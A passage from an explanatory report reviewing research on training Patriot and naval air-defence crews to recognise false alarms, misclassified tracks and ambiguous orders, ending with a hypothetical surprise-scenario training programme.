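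- Evaluate: ask how far-fetched those explanations are. If they stretch belief too much, build a different story.
- Plan: prepare for the possibility that the preferred story is wrong.

A full story of an attack explains why the enemy would want to attack, why it chose this target and this kind of aircraft, how the aircraft found the target, and how it will get into position to fire. Less experienced officers often looked only at speed, height, range and heading.

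In one of the incidents, an aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran. It was flying low, and it did not answer IFF challenges. All of this suggested an attack, except that the aircraft was slow. The officer in charge of air defence could think of a harmless explanation, since friendly crews sometimes switched off their transponders near hostile territory and forgot to switch them on again. But he took the possibility of an attack seriously, and looked for reasons why an attacker might fly slowly:

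1. It might be searching for the ship by eye. But then it would have flown a search pattern, and it was flying straight.
2. It might already know the ship's position from intelligence on shore. But it was not heading directly for the ship.
3. It might be searching electronically. But its radar was giving off no signals.
4. It might intend to fire blind. He could not rule this out, but he thought it unlikely.

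To believe this was an attack, the officer now had to assume that the pilot would shoot without knowing where the target was. The officer held fire and aimed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The aircraft immediately switched on its transponder and gave a friendly reply.

The reasoning helped because most of his explanations predicted something he could look for. He was also lucky in the cause of the silence, because the same warning would have got no reply from the Tornado, whose IFF equipment had failed.

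To help trainees find assumptions they have not noticed, instructors tell them that an infallible crystal ball shows their conclusion is wrong, and ask how the evidence could still be true. When the trainees find an explanation, the instructors say that it is wrong too. One exercise uses a real case in which two Iranian fighters circled their base in daylight and repeatedly locked their fire-control radar on to an American cruiser. If the instructors say the fighters are hostile, trainees suggest that they are a diversion or are waiting for other aircraft. If the instructors say they are not hostile, trainees suggest a radar test, a broken radio or harassment. The cruiser's captain concluded that it was harassment, but readied his defences anyway. After about 30 minutes of such practice, trainees began to look for exceptions without the crystal ball.

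A Patriot instructor could do the same with an anti-radiation missile symbol. If told that the crystal ball showed the object was not a missile, a crew that knew the return routes might suggest that it was a friendly aircraft descending to its base with a failed transponder. To support the view that it was an attack, the crew would also need to explain what launched the missile. They could ask whether the enemy had such a weapon and whether anyone had seen an aircraft that could carry it.

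One danger of the method is that officers who practise explaining away awkward evidence might become better at it, and the crew of the Vincennes may have made that mistake. Cohen and colleagues compare each such explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back, but the officer must still judge how much stretching is too much. The method also cannot correct false data. If four people tell an officer that a climbing aircraft is descending, the officer will test the story against a descent that isn't happening.

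### What the naval trials found

In the first trial, at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, at the Naval Postgraduate School, 35 officers from four services received about four hours of training over two sessions and were tested before and after. Officers in both trials had served for 9.5 years on average.

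In the tests, each officer watched a simulated encounter that stopped three times for written questions. The officers had to assess a track, list evidence against an assessment and defend one they did not believe. The table gives averages per stop, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Trial 1: untrained | Trial 1: trained | Trial 2: before | Trial 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
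| Pieces of conflicting evidence found | 0.9 | 1.4* | 1.6 | 2.6* |
| Explanations offered for that evidence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3* |
| Alternative assessments suggested | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8* |
| Agreement with an expert, in the one scenario that showed an effect | 43% | 77%* | 60% | 81% (significant at the first stop only) |

The extra ideas did not lower the average quality of the officers' arguments. A retired naval officer rated the arguments from the second trial without knowing which came from trained officers, and they averaged 5.3 out of 10 before training and 5.4 after. Arguments based on a track's movements fell from 61 per cent of the total before training to 51 per cent afterwards. The training did not seem to make the officers indecisive, as the gap in confidence between their first and second choices grew slightly in both trials, though not significantly.

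The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The retired officer who wrote the scenarios also supplied the right answers, so "accuracy" here means agreeing with him. The second trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the officers getting used to the simulator, especially since only about half of them were from the Navy.

The first trial did have a control group, but it raises the same problem as training with unreliable automation. In the scenario that showed an effect, the approaching aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely to call the aircraft hostile, while trained officers, like the expert, were more likely to offer help with the rescue. The training may have improved their judgement, or it may only have made them less willing to call anything hostile. Trained officers did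 no worse in the other scenario, but that is reassuring only if some of the tracks in it were real threats.

### Problems that nobody had practised

The naval officers faced new scenarios in their final tests, but these were of much the same kind as the ones they had practised. *The effects of Critical Thinking Instruction on Training Complex Decision Making* (Helsdingen, Van den Bosch and colleagues, 2010) tested more directly whether the reasoning carries over. In two field studies, everyone did the same scenario exercises, but only half received instruction in critical thinking. In the first study, which used a simplified training environment, the instructed group made better decisions both during training and in the test. In the second, which used a much more realistic environment, the instruction improved both the decisions and the reasoning behind them, specifically on problems the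 trainees had not practised.

These are probably the most useful results for anyone designing surprise scenarios. Both groups did the same exercises, so practice alone cannot explain the difference.

The timing of the questions may matter too. Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer (2011), in *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning*, prompted students to think critically before each practice case, after it or not at all. This was the experiment in which random practice helped students with new problems. Prompts after each case improved those students' results further, while students who practised one type of case at a time gained a little from prompts beforehand. According to the website Global Cognition, the students practised judging crimes and then had to judge traffic offences, so the new problems were quite different on the surface.

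Teaching critical thinking in general is less promising. *An Evaluative Review of Barriers to Critical Thinking* reports that explicit instruction improves it, but that getting people to apply it in other settings has been a problem. Cohen and colleagues thought their own method made little sense unless it was tied to a particular field. An operator who is told in the crystal ball exercise that a missile label is wrong can offer few other explanations without knowing how Patriot recognises missiles. Patriot soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of the system as their most harmful problem, so a course in reasoning could not replace lessons on how the weapon works.

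### Letting trainees make mistakes

In error-management training, trainees explore a task with little step-by-step guidance, and instructors tell them that mistakes are a useful way to learn. Conventional training instead leads people through the correct steps so that they make as few mistakes as possible.

In a 2008 meta-analysis, Keith and Frese found that error-management training had a clear advantage over other methods on tasks that differed in structure from those practised, but a much smaller one on similar tasks. In the same year, Bell and Kozlowski reported that free exploration and encouragement to make errors both helped people adapt after training on a simulated radar task.

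This pattern is desirable for unbriefed surprises, but the method depends on trainees discovering their mistakes. Many of the experiments taught people to use computer software, where a wrong command usually has a visible result. An operator who fires at a mislabelled jet in a simulator sees a successful interception unless somebody reveals what the target was. The Army also certifies Patriot crews by testing them, and soldiers will not explore freely if they think every mistake counts against them, so units would have to keep this practice separate from certification.

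### A trainer built for Patriot

Graves and colleagues designed the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer for new tactical control officers and assistants. They had watched crews in certification exercises and found that crews faced decisions beyond putting tasks in order in only about half the simulated battles. When crews did badly, trainers usually repeated the scenario or ran a similar one. The researchers wanted trainees to make many more decisions in a short time.

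The trainer's developers asked 26 Patriot specialists what kinds of events force a crew to think, and settled on nine. These "decision-triggering" events included a wrongly classified track, an anti-radiation missile launch, a mass attack and an equipment fault that limits what the system can do. The developers then wrote an imaginary war in the south-eastern United States, using public information about Cold War enemy weapons. The trainer therefore contained nothing classified, and instructors could hand it out on a disk.

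Trainees see a series of still radar pictures and a page of information sorted under mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. They choose or rank their actions and mark the facts that influenced them. The trainer compares their answers with those agreed by a panel of four Patriot specialists and explains the panel's reasons. The first of five modules gives feedback after every decision. In the last three, trainees make several decisions before they get feedback. A poor choice leads to bad consequences in the story, so they have to work out where they went wrong.

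The scoring allows for partly right answers. Suppose that there are five possible actions, and that the experts rank A first, C second and E third and reject B and D. The trainer gives each rejected action a rank of 4, then adds up the squared differences between the trainee's ranks and the experts'. A trainee who ranks A, C and D scores 2, because D and E are each one place out:

(3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)² = 2

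A trainee who picks the experts' three actions in reverse order scores 8, because A and E are each two places out:

(3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 8

The worst possible score in this example is 26. The first trainee's score is 8 per cent of that, which the trainer reports as "similar" to the experts, and the second's is 31 per cent, which it reports as "related". Getting the order wrong is therefore penalised more here than replacing the third action, which makes sense if the most urgent threat has to come first.

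Twenty soldiers from the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade tried the trainer in a single session of a little over two hours. Most were tactical control assistants. None was a commissioned officer, although lieutenants often make the firing decisions. Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the first module to between 42 and 53 per cent in the last three. The drop shows that the later problems were hard, but it doesn't show whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

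The main evidence of learning was the soldiers' ratings of their own skills. Eighteen of them rated themselves before and after training on a scale from 0 to 7. All 11 ratings rose, six of them significantly. For example, the rating for setting priorities among tasks rose from 3.9 to 4.9, and the rating for anticipating the intent of a track or hostile formation rose from 4.4 to 5.2. The rating for countering a wrongly classified track, the skill most relevant to the events of 2003, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which was not a significant increase.

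Most soldiers said the training was useful, but they could not tell from it alone whether they would now make better decisions in a real battle. They gave both sets of ratings after they had finished, when they knew the researchers hoped for an improvement, and no comparison group spent the two hours on something else. The statistical evidence is also weaker than "six out of 11" suggests, because none of the results would pass a common correction for testing 11 skills at once. That correction would require a p-value below about 0.0045, and the lowest was 0.009. Graves and colleagues say they cannot definitively claim any improvement in performance on operations.

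The expert answers also have limits. Specialists often disagreed, and the researchers gave up the idea of a single best answer. Two soldiers became visibly frustrated, particularly when the panel rated a swarm of Harpy drones, which attack radars, as a far greater threat than they had. The soldiers may have missed the danger. But when a threat is new to everyone, agreement among the panel is weaker evidence that an answer is right, and soldiers may learn more from arguing about the answer than from their score. Some soldiers also found that their answers differed from the panel's because their own battery followed different procedures.

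### Borrowing the experience of others

Several other courses use short cases to give people experience that would take years to gain at work. Large exercises take so much time and effort that each person gets few chances to make decisions, as *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) points out. A tactical decision game can be as simple as a written situation, a decision and a discussion.

The US Army's Think Like a Commander training program gives officers unfamiliar tactical problems and coaches them in habits that experienced commanders share, such as keeping the larger mission in view, treating the enemy as a thinking opponent, and considering timing and what might go wrong. These habits are broad enough to apply to new situations, but they come from ground combat. An air-defence version would need its own habits, such as checking whether any other radar can see the object.

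In ShadowBox, a training method developed by Gary Klein, trainees work through a case that stops at several points. At each stop they rank their options or the information they would want, write down their reasons, and then read how a small group of experts ranked the same items and why. The method doesn't require an experienced instructor to be present, which could help Patriot units where a junior soldier may be doing the training. The Patriot trainer works in much the same way, and with both methods trainees may learn the experts' preferences without learning how to reach them.

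Dutch researchers have combined cases with lessons in reasoning. *Critical thinking in tactical decision games* describes a pilot study in which the combination met its training goals, and instructors and students valued the depth of the discussion. *Training critical thinking for tactical command* reports that trainees made more and better contingency plans after critical-thinking training, and that the Dutch navy and army were using the results to develop new courses. Contingency plans are useful to measure because a crew can act faster when it is wrong if it has planned for that possibility.

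The Royal Australian Air Force's course in high-consequence decision-making uses real disasters. *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017) describes cases including the Vincennes and two American Black Hawk helicopters, carrying 26 people, that American fighters shot down over northern Iraq. Maclean spends many pages on details such as the fighter pilots' choice of one IFF mode as their main check, which he believes the official investigators overlooked. The course also covers the US Marines in Beirut, where the failure was not stopping an attack. Including this case is a good choice because people who studied only mistaken attacks might conclude that holding fire is always safer.

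The Australian course began with junior intelligence staff, who may know more about a particular sensor than their superiors and need the confidence to speak up. Instructors do not assess them, so that they can concentrate on learning. This is reasonable teaching, but it leaves little evidence of whether the course works beyond Maclean's own view that the programme has been a great success.

Of these methods, critical-thinking training has the best support for weapons crews. Its trials used realistic tactical problems, some had comparison groups, and one of the Dutch field studies found a benefit on problems that trainees had not practised. Error-management training has been tested in more experiments, but most of them used tasks less like air defence. The Patriot trainer has the most relevant content, but the evidence that it works is much weaker. The case-based courses are cheap and could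 plausibly work, and an army could test them by giving trained and untrained crews the same unfamiliar tracks.

### Is there time to think?

A crew with less than a minute to act cannot work through four explanations and then start on a rival story. Deliberate reasoning takes time, even with help. In *Supporting decision making by a critical thinking tool* (2005), 60 people played crisis managers looking for the cause of accidents. Those who used a tool that made them spell out how the evidence supported their conclusion made better decisions but took longer. The naval trials do not show whether officers can reason this way in real time, because the simulation stopped while they wrote down their thoughts.

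Cohen and colleagues recognised the problem and taught officers when not to use the method. They taught that an officer should probably act at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious and something about the situation is unusual. By this rule, the crew that shot down the Tornado should probably have fired, because nothing on their screen looked unusual.

The rule gives a better answer if a crew knows how much time it has. Less experienced naval officers stopped thinking as soon as their ship came within the published range of the enemy's weapons. More experienced ones asked at what range this enemy had fired in the past and what it would have to do before firing, such as change altitude. They also decided in advance what would make them fire. A Patriot crew could work out before a shift how long it can safely watch an anti-radiation missile track. Even a short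 wait might have let the computer correct its label for the Tornado.

Crews can also do much of the reasoning before or after an engagement. Charles Vandepeer, who helped start the Australian course, argues in the foreword to Maclean's book that by the last few seconds it is probably too late to shape the decision. A crew could use the crystal ball at the start of a shift, list ways the next missile alarm might be false, and choose a quick check for each. After an exercise, when there is no hurry, instructors can ask the same questions about the crew's decisions. In the 2011 experiment, the students who benefited most from prompts also received them after they had decided.

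Some encounters leave time to reason. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes, which is long enough to ask why an attacker would be climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, although he was also fighting gunboats. A ballistic missile leaves much less time, and a crew with only seconds will have to rely on what it prepared. That preparation may not help if nobody has imagined the cause of the false alarm, and these methods offer little else.

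## How do crews learn to adapt together?

When a crew has not imagined the cause of a false alarm, someone at another post may still have information that shows the alarm is false. That person has to realise it matters, pass it on in time and persuade whoever is about to fire. Short courses in teamwork have improved how naval teams work together in simulators, and practice with disrupted coordination has helped crews operating simulated drones cope with new situations. Researchers mostly measured coordination or mission success, so these results are weaker evidence that a missile crew would fire at the right targets.

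### What one operator cannot do alone

Several people take part in a Patriot firing decision, and each has only some of the information. The assistant may notice that a track is descending too slowly for a missile, while the communications operator has just logged a message about returning aircraft. The tactical control officer, who has to decide, may know neither fact. Drzymala and colleagues give a similar example, in which a crew member does not realise that someone at another post has information that could change the decision.

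Crews also need to say what an order is for. On 2 April 2003, the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" without saying that he meant only to prepare. If an order includes its purpose, as in "launchers to ready, but hold fire", an operator who knows that the battery is in automatic mode can point out that the two instructions conflict.

When one crew member has too much work, others have to take on some of it. Patriot soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that an operator will inevitably have to do another person's job at times, and that this goes wrong when the operator doesn't understand that job. Even experienced operators can overload themselves if they habitually take on other people's tasks. An overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help, so someone else has to notice and offer it.

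Challenging a senior is probably the hardest task. On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but this did not change the decision. In a Patriot shelter, a private may have to challenge a lieutenant. A junior operator might find it easier to report a fact that the officer can check, such as "no other radar has this track", than to say that the decision feels wrong.

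Airlines teach these skills as crew resource management. Hawley and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration also uses its principles with air traffic controllers, and they think Patriot crews may need something similar. They add that each member must first be competent at their own job, and that the crew needs time working together. They give no results from trying such a course with Patriot crews.

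How an army staffs its crews may matter as much as any training course. According to the same report, Israel's Patriot force put three officers in the control station during alerts, and officers needed at least 31 months of training and unit service to qualify as senior tactical control officers. It chose tactical directors from people who had served in these crews and gave them six more weeks of training. A director with that background should know what effect an order will have at the battery. Smaller differences in rank might also make it easier to object, although Hawley and colleagues had no data comparing Israeli and American crews on this.

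### The Navy's experiment on teamwork under stress

The losses involving USS Stark and USS Vincennes led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision-Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Earlier programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, writes that TADMUS also studied how people decide under stress, and developed training and new displays to help them. Green, a naval officer, took part in one of the programme's experiments as a student and analysed it for his master's thesis.

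The experiment tested whether teams could learn to change how they coordinate when they come under stress. Twelve teams of five, at two military schools, played the staff of a cruiser's combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew tracks aircraft and directs the fighting. Each team first handled two scenarios in the Persian Gulf, one of them harder because the workload was heavier and the information more ambiguous. The teams then split into three groups of four:

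- The control teams had no significant training.
- The second group learned to recognise signs of stress in one another and to adapt, for instance by helping an overloaded colleague. They watched acted examples of good and bad teamwork and practised in two scenarios.
- The third group had the same course. In addition, a prompt every three minutes reminded the tactical action officer, who led the team, to tell everyone how he saw the situation.

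All the teams then handled two more scenarios.

The course drew on a distinction between explicit and implicit coordination. In explicit coordination, people ask for what they need and others answer. This works well in quiet periods but takes up time and attention in busy ones. In implicit coordination, people anticipate what a colleague needs and supply it without being asked. This requires them to have much the same picture of the situation, which psychologists call a shared mental model. After the leader's update, the others needed to report only what did not fit it.

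That rule could help in air defence because it makes reporting a doubt routine. If a tactical control officer announces that a track is an anti-radiation missile, the communications operator's job is then to mention the aircraft due back on that route. The updates could also do harm. Once a leader announces a conclusion, junior members may fit their reports to it, much as the crew of the Vincennes may have done after somebody called the airliner an F-14. A team that has learned to keep its messages short under stress may also treat a vague doubt as a distraction.

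Two observers at each site scored the teams from 1 to 7 on separate lists of performance and teamwork items. Training made a significant difference to both (p = 0.011 for performance and p = 0.008 for teamwork). Based on Green's figures, training explained about 38 per cent of the variation in performance and about 40 per cent of the variation in teamwork that remained after accounting for starting scores and stress level.

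These are large effects, but there are several reasons to trust them less than the p-values suggest:

- Green analysed 24 test runs as if they were independent, although they came from only 12 teams.
- The trained teams had extra practice, which could account for some of their improvement.
- The two sites used different observers, and those at one site gave higher scores. At the other, the teams in the third group were already scoring near the top before they had any training.
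- Observers could hear the three-minute updates, so they could probably tell which teams had received the fullest training.

The performance scale may have been unreliable. Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999) report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting observers to agree when using a later version of the scale had been a major challenge, and that they had to redesign it.

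It is less clear whether the course helped more under high stress. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes the same experiment and reports that performance improved especially under high stress. Green found no significant effect of stress, but he tested only whether stress changed scores overall, not whether training helped more under stress. In his graphs, teams that had only the course improved more in the easier scenarios, while teams that also had regular updates improved about equally in the easier and harder ones. The updates may therefore have been what kept teams coordinated under stress, but four teams in each group are too few to show it.

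Entin and Serfaty appear to have published this experiment in 1999 as *Adaptive Team Coordination*, so that paper should not count as a second success for the method. They reported that trained teams improved, outperformed the control group, and changed their communication as expected.

The main weakness of this evidence for unbriefed surprises is that the final test reused the two scenarios the teams had already played, with the stress levels swapped. The control teams had seen them too, so familiarity cannot explain the difference between the groups, but no team faced a new kind of event. Green also says the main purpose was to see how teams adapted, not to judge whether their decisions were right. A team could therefore have scored well on teamwork while agreeing smoothly on a wrong decision.

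Other research makes it more plausible that the benefit extends to new situations. In a 2000 study, Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu tested three-person crews of students in a tank simulation. Briefings from leaders and training in how to interact both improved the crews' shared understanding. Shared understanding and the quality of communication predicted performance more strongly in an unfamiliar environment than in a familiar one. A 2007 meta-analysis by Salas, Nichols and Driskell found that team training improved performance overall, with coordination and adaptation training contributing most. The TADMUS work was a major source of studies on such training, so the meta-analysis is only partly independent of it.

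### Fitting the training into a busy course

The TADMUS researchers developed several other kinds of training. Johnston and colleagues estimated that a team would need about 12½ hours to do all of it. They thought this was impractical for their final experiment, so they prioritized decision-making and teamwork over managing stress.

The shorter programme took about five and a half hours. It began with a computer course on decision-making, which borrowed from critical-thinking training developed by Cohen and colleagues. A half-hour workshop then taught people to recognise good and bad teamwork, and teams spent the last two and a half hours on two scenarios with reviews. Instructors ran the first review, and the student playing the commanding officer ran the second, so that the team would learn to correct itself.

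In part of each review, the rest of the team looked at a new display that the commanding officer and tactical action officer had during the scenario, so they could see what their leaders could and could not see. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which communication improved once people knew what information their coworkers needed. A Patriot battalion could do something similar by letting battery crews watch an exercise from the tactical director's post.

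Researchers planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the new display with eight that had neither. Smith, Johnston and Paris reported in 2003 that the combination improved decision-making. The comparison suited the Navy's question, which was whether the whole package worked, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from training. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, mainly to test the procedure. Knowing how much the training contributed matters for Patriot because a battalion can change its exercises much sooner than the Army can replace its displays.

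### Staying calm under a new kind of stress

Even people who know how to work together may stop doing so when frightened. Stress-exposure training usually starts by explaining how stress affects people, then teaches ways to control it, then has trainees practise the task under increasing stress. Instructors cannot safely reproduce a missile attack, so the training's value depends on whether learning to cope with one kind of stress helps people cope with another.

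In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) trained people to handle one type of stress on one task. They found that the training still helped when they changed either the source of stress or the task.

A later experiment tested this outside the laboratory. *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* describes 30 people with no flying experience who learned basic skills in a flight simulator. Half, chosen at random, also learned ways to cope with stress and practised with a hand or foot in icy water, a standard stress test called a cold pressor. They later flew a real light aircraft more smoothly than the others. The experiment is probably also the second of three in a 2009 thesis, *Stress effects on transfer from virtual environment flight training*, which tested whether the training carried over to a new, real-world source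 of stress.

It is encouraging that training in icy water helped people fly an aircraft for the first time, since the two tasks are so different. Patriot instructors may be able to use simple stressors, such as noise, fatigue or interruptions, without imitating combat closely. But flying smoothly is a matter of control, and a calm crew can still make the wrong decision. Public accounts contain little evidence that panic caused the loss of the Tornado, so stress training would have helped the Patriot crew only if it had left them with enough attention to question the system's label for the aircraft.

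### Blocking the usual way of working

Crews settle into habits about who tells what to whom. In perturbation training, instructors block one of these lines of communication during practice so that the crew has to find another. An instructor could, for example, cut a battery's link to its battalion halfway through an exercise. The crew would then have to ask a neighbouring battery whether it could see the same track, and somebody would have to take on the extra radio work.

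The method changes how the crew gets its information instead of adding false tracks to the exercise, so an instructor can use it even when every track on the screen is labeled correctly.

Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training Adaptive Teams*, compared three ways to train three-person crews, who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Some crews learned a fixed procedure for coordinating, some learned about one another's jobs (cross-training), and the rest had their coordination disrupted during practice (perturbation training). In two of the three missions designed to test adaptation, the crews with perturbation training performed significantly better than the others. Cross-trained crews did best in the remaining mission and gained the most shared knowledge about teamwork. Crews that had learned the fixed procedure adapted least well.

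This experiment tests unbriefed surprises more directly than the Navy's, because its test missions contained new situations. It also supports the criticism of Patriot's drills, at least for communication within a crew. The researchers conclude that teams can transfer the experience to new situations in the real world, but a simulator experiment alone cannot establish that. The drone crews' missions also depended on getting information to the right person, not on judging whether an ambiguous aircraft was a threat.

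Keeping crews together may not help them adapt to surprises. *Team coordination dynamics* compared intact teams with mixed teams, whose members had not worked together for long. When the researchers introduced unexpected "roadblocks", the mixed teams adapted better. Hawley and colleagues, however, wanted stable Patriot crews with plenty of time to develop as a team.

Both could be right. People need to work together to become competent, but a crew with a long history may rely on one way of coordinating, as the practised volunteers in Luchins's experiment did when measuring water. The difference between the teams appeared in a mathematical analysis of their coordination patterns but not in more traditional measures, so it is weak grounds for breaking up experienced crews. A battalion could sensibly keep its crews together and replace one member in an occasional exercise.

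Crews can adapt while keeping some of their routines. In *Coordination restructuring in team training*, David and colleagues (2026) found that high-performing teams moved more often between phases of coordination but also spent more time in a settled state. When coordination became disordered, they combined standard behaviour with speaking up and monitoring without being asked. Low-performing teams showed less initiative. The study does not show that teaching people to speak up would have made the weaker teams strong, since more capable people may find it easier both to speak up and to perform well. Instructors can still look for these behaviours when they disrupt an exercise.

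### When a machine helps the team coordinate

Automated aids may take over some of this coordination. Mullins and Fiore studied teams with an autonomous decision aid meant to improve how they shared information. Their measure, which compares a team's performance with the workload its members report, could be useful in training, although they did not test a training method. Two missile crews might get the same score in an exercise even though one had attention to spare and the other was barely keeping up. The second crew would probably cope worse if its radio failed.

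An aid that sends everyone the same picture could also give everyone the same error. Without the aid, an operator who has looked at a different source may disagree with the label. If all three operators look at the same automated summary, their agreement adds almost no evidence. Trainers who use such aids would therefore need exercises in which the shared picture is wrong and only one person can see the evidence against it. The perturbation experiment did not test this, because its crews had to repair their coordination rather than question a shared picture.

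### Organisations that expect to be wrong

A crew member who speaks up in training may stop doing so in a unit that punishes delay or treats every doubt as a lack of confidence. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe examined this larger setting in 2001 by describing high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, which do dangerous and unpredictable work with few serious accidents. One air traffic manager told Hawley and colleagues that 99.9 per cent reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

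Hawley and colleagues summarise five habits that these organisations share. They treat small failures and near misses as warnings about the whole system. They distrust simple explanations, and their leaders keep in touch with what happens on the front line. They expect errors and train people to recover from them. They let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank.

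The first habit might have led the Army to warn Patriot crews before 2003 about the misclassified aircraft in its tests. The last habit would give the private in the shelter a better chance of being heard. But it is hard to apply with less than a minute to act, because the crew has no time to work out who the expert is. They would have to agree beforehand who can call for a hold, and on what evidence.

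It is much harder to show that a unit can become reliable by copying these habits. Weick and Sutcliffe described organisations that were already successful, so the habits may have caused the success, or both may have come from careful selection, long training and generous staffing. Some unreliable organisations may have the same habits. Describing a wary organisation also doesn't explain how to train one, and Hawley and colleagues cite no experiment in which a unit adopted the five habits and then made fewer mistakes. They warn that people find it difficult to stay wary all the time, and that submarine crews and air traffic controllers had to develop their own cultures, which sometimes conflicted with the larger organisations they belonged to.

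Unlike Patriot crews, air traffic controllers also have a steady supply of near misses to study, because they handle real aircraft every day and soon find out when two have come too close. A Patriot battalion in peacetime would have to get most of its near misses from exercises, so someone has to design exercises in which crews can nearly fail.

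## How is a scenario with an unbriefed surprise built, run and debriefed?

A crew learns little from a near miss in an exercise unless the instructors have planned it. The near miss should surprise only the crew, so the instructors need to know beforehand which skill it is meant to train, what a good response would look like and how they will explain the result afterwards.

### From a skill to the next scenario

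Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, give air-defence units a training cycle adapted from work by Cannon-Bowers, Burns, Salas and Pruitt. Suppose a battalion wants its operators to get better at spotting a wrong missile label. The cycle would then run as follows:

1. Instructors list the skills the job requires. One is judging whether a track's behaviour fits its label.
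2. They turn the skill into a learning objective, such as "the crew compares a new missile label with the track's earlier speed and path before it fires".
3. They write an event that calls for the skill. Here, the computer would change an aircraft's label to "missile" while its speed stayed the same.
4. They define measures and standards. A measure describes behaviour precisely enough for an evaluator to decide whether it happened, such as somebody mentioning the unchanged speed. A standard sets how much of that behaviour is good enough.
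5. They run the scenario and diagnose any failure. The crew may not have known that the label could be wrong, or one operator may have known and said nothing.
6. They give feedback in an after-action review.
7. They choose the next scenario to practise whatever went badly.

Trainers can easily do the third step without the others, and the equipment may encourage this. In *Scenario-Based Training*, Stretton and Johnston reviewed more than 20 training systems for the US Navy in the 1990s. Sixteen gave instructors adequate control over a running scenario, but only six helped them assess performance, and only two gave feedback beyond a replay. Just one formally linked training objectives to events, and none set performance goals. Newer simulators may do better, but a unit can still check whether each event in its own exercises serves a training objective.

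### Writing the answers before the run

In event-based training, instructors insert each event at a planned moment and write down the acceptable responses beforehand, so they know when to watch and what to watch for. Two instructors are also more likely to agree on whether a crew asked the battalion about a track than on whether it showed "good judgement".

Stretton and Johnston separate the events that instructors will assess from background events, such as airliners passing through. Background events matter in a surprise scenario because a crew that sees only one object on the screen can guess that it is the test. Stretton and Johnston also suggest raising the difficulty by making tracks more ambiguous, for example by having a hostile aircraft follow a commercial one.

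The main risk is that a crew does something sensible that nobody listed. Instructors can reduce this risk by describing what a response must achieve instead of prescribing one action. For example, the criterion "Finds out whether another radar shows the object" lets the crew call either the battalion or a neighbouring battery. If a crew finds another good method, the instructors should credit the crew and add the method to the list.

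### A programme with five anomaly classes

The following programme is hypothetical and uses no classified information. It has five anomaly classes, each with four variants.

| Anomaly class | Common cause | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| False track | Interference makes the radar show a missile that does not exist | One track in an empty sky; a false track beside two real missiles; a track that vanishes and returns; the same false track at two neighbouring batteries |
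| Misclassified aircraft | A friendly aircraft's flight matches the computer's criteria for a missile | A jet descending to its base; a jet diving on a ground target; a drone labelled as a cruise missile; a damaged jet diverting to another airfield |
| Lost data link | The crew's picture of the wider airspace is incomplete or out of date | The link fails with an alarm; it freezes silently and leaves old tracks on the screen; only some tracks arrive; positions arrive late, so one aircraft appears twice |
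| Conflicting identification | Two sources disagree about whose aircraft it is | A hostile jet flies close behind a friendly one that answers IFF; an aircraft on the battalion's friendly list gives no IFF reply; two batteries identify one track differently; two tracks cross and swap identities |
| Ambiguous order | An order can mean two things | "Launchers to ready" with no purpose given; a hold-fire order that does not say which targets it covers; an order about a track number that two units use for different objects; a relayed order with its first words missing |

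The variants differ in what the crew must do as well as in scenery. A crew facing a false track can usually ask a neighbouring battery whether it sees the same object. In the last false-track variant, the neighbour has the same interference and says yes, so a crew that had only memorised "ask the neighbour" would fail. The crew needs to check with a different kind of radar.

Crews train on the first four classes in 16 surprise runs, mixed with eight ordinary ones. If each run takes ten minutes and each review 20, the 24 runs and their reviews take 12 hours, which a battalion could spread over six weekly two-hour sessions. Graves and colleagues thought their Patriot trainer would work better over several sessions than in one, because trainees and instructors would have more time for discussion.

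Only crews that already know the basics should start this programme. Soldiers told Hawley's team that the entry-level Patriot crew certificate was really a "learner's permit". A crew at that level can handle situations in which things are as they appear, so it is about ready to start.

The system works properly in the eight ordinary runs, four of which contain a real attack and four only friendly traffic. Operators learn from these runs what normal looks like, and a crew that wastes time doubting everything does badly in them. Two of the four variants in each training class also include a real attack. That makes 12 of the 24 runs, so a crew that learned always to hold fire would fail half the course.

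Instructors should vary the number of ordinary runs in each session, so that crews cannot work out by elimination what is coming. They should also remind crews that faults are far more common in training than in service.

The crew will soon notice that two out of three runs contain a fault, so the course cannot reproduce the shock of a first failure after months of reliable service. The transfer test can come closer, because instructors put the four ambiguous orders into routine exercises a few weeks later, mixed with ordinary runs and real attacks. The first ambiguous order is the most informative, because the crew will be watching for others after it. Crews who spent the same 12 hours on standard exercises also take the test.

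Ambiguous orders are a demanding choice for the test because practice with doubtful tracks might help a crew question another doubtful track but not a commander. If several battalions took part, each could withhold a different class, so the results would depend less on how hard any one class is.

### One run, minute by minute

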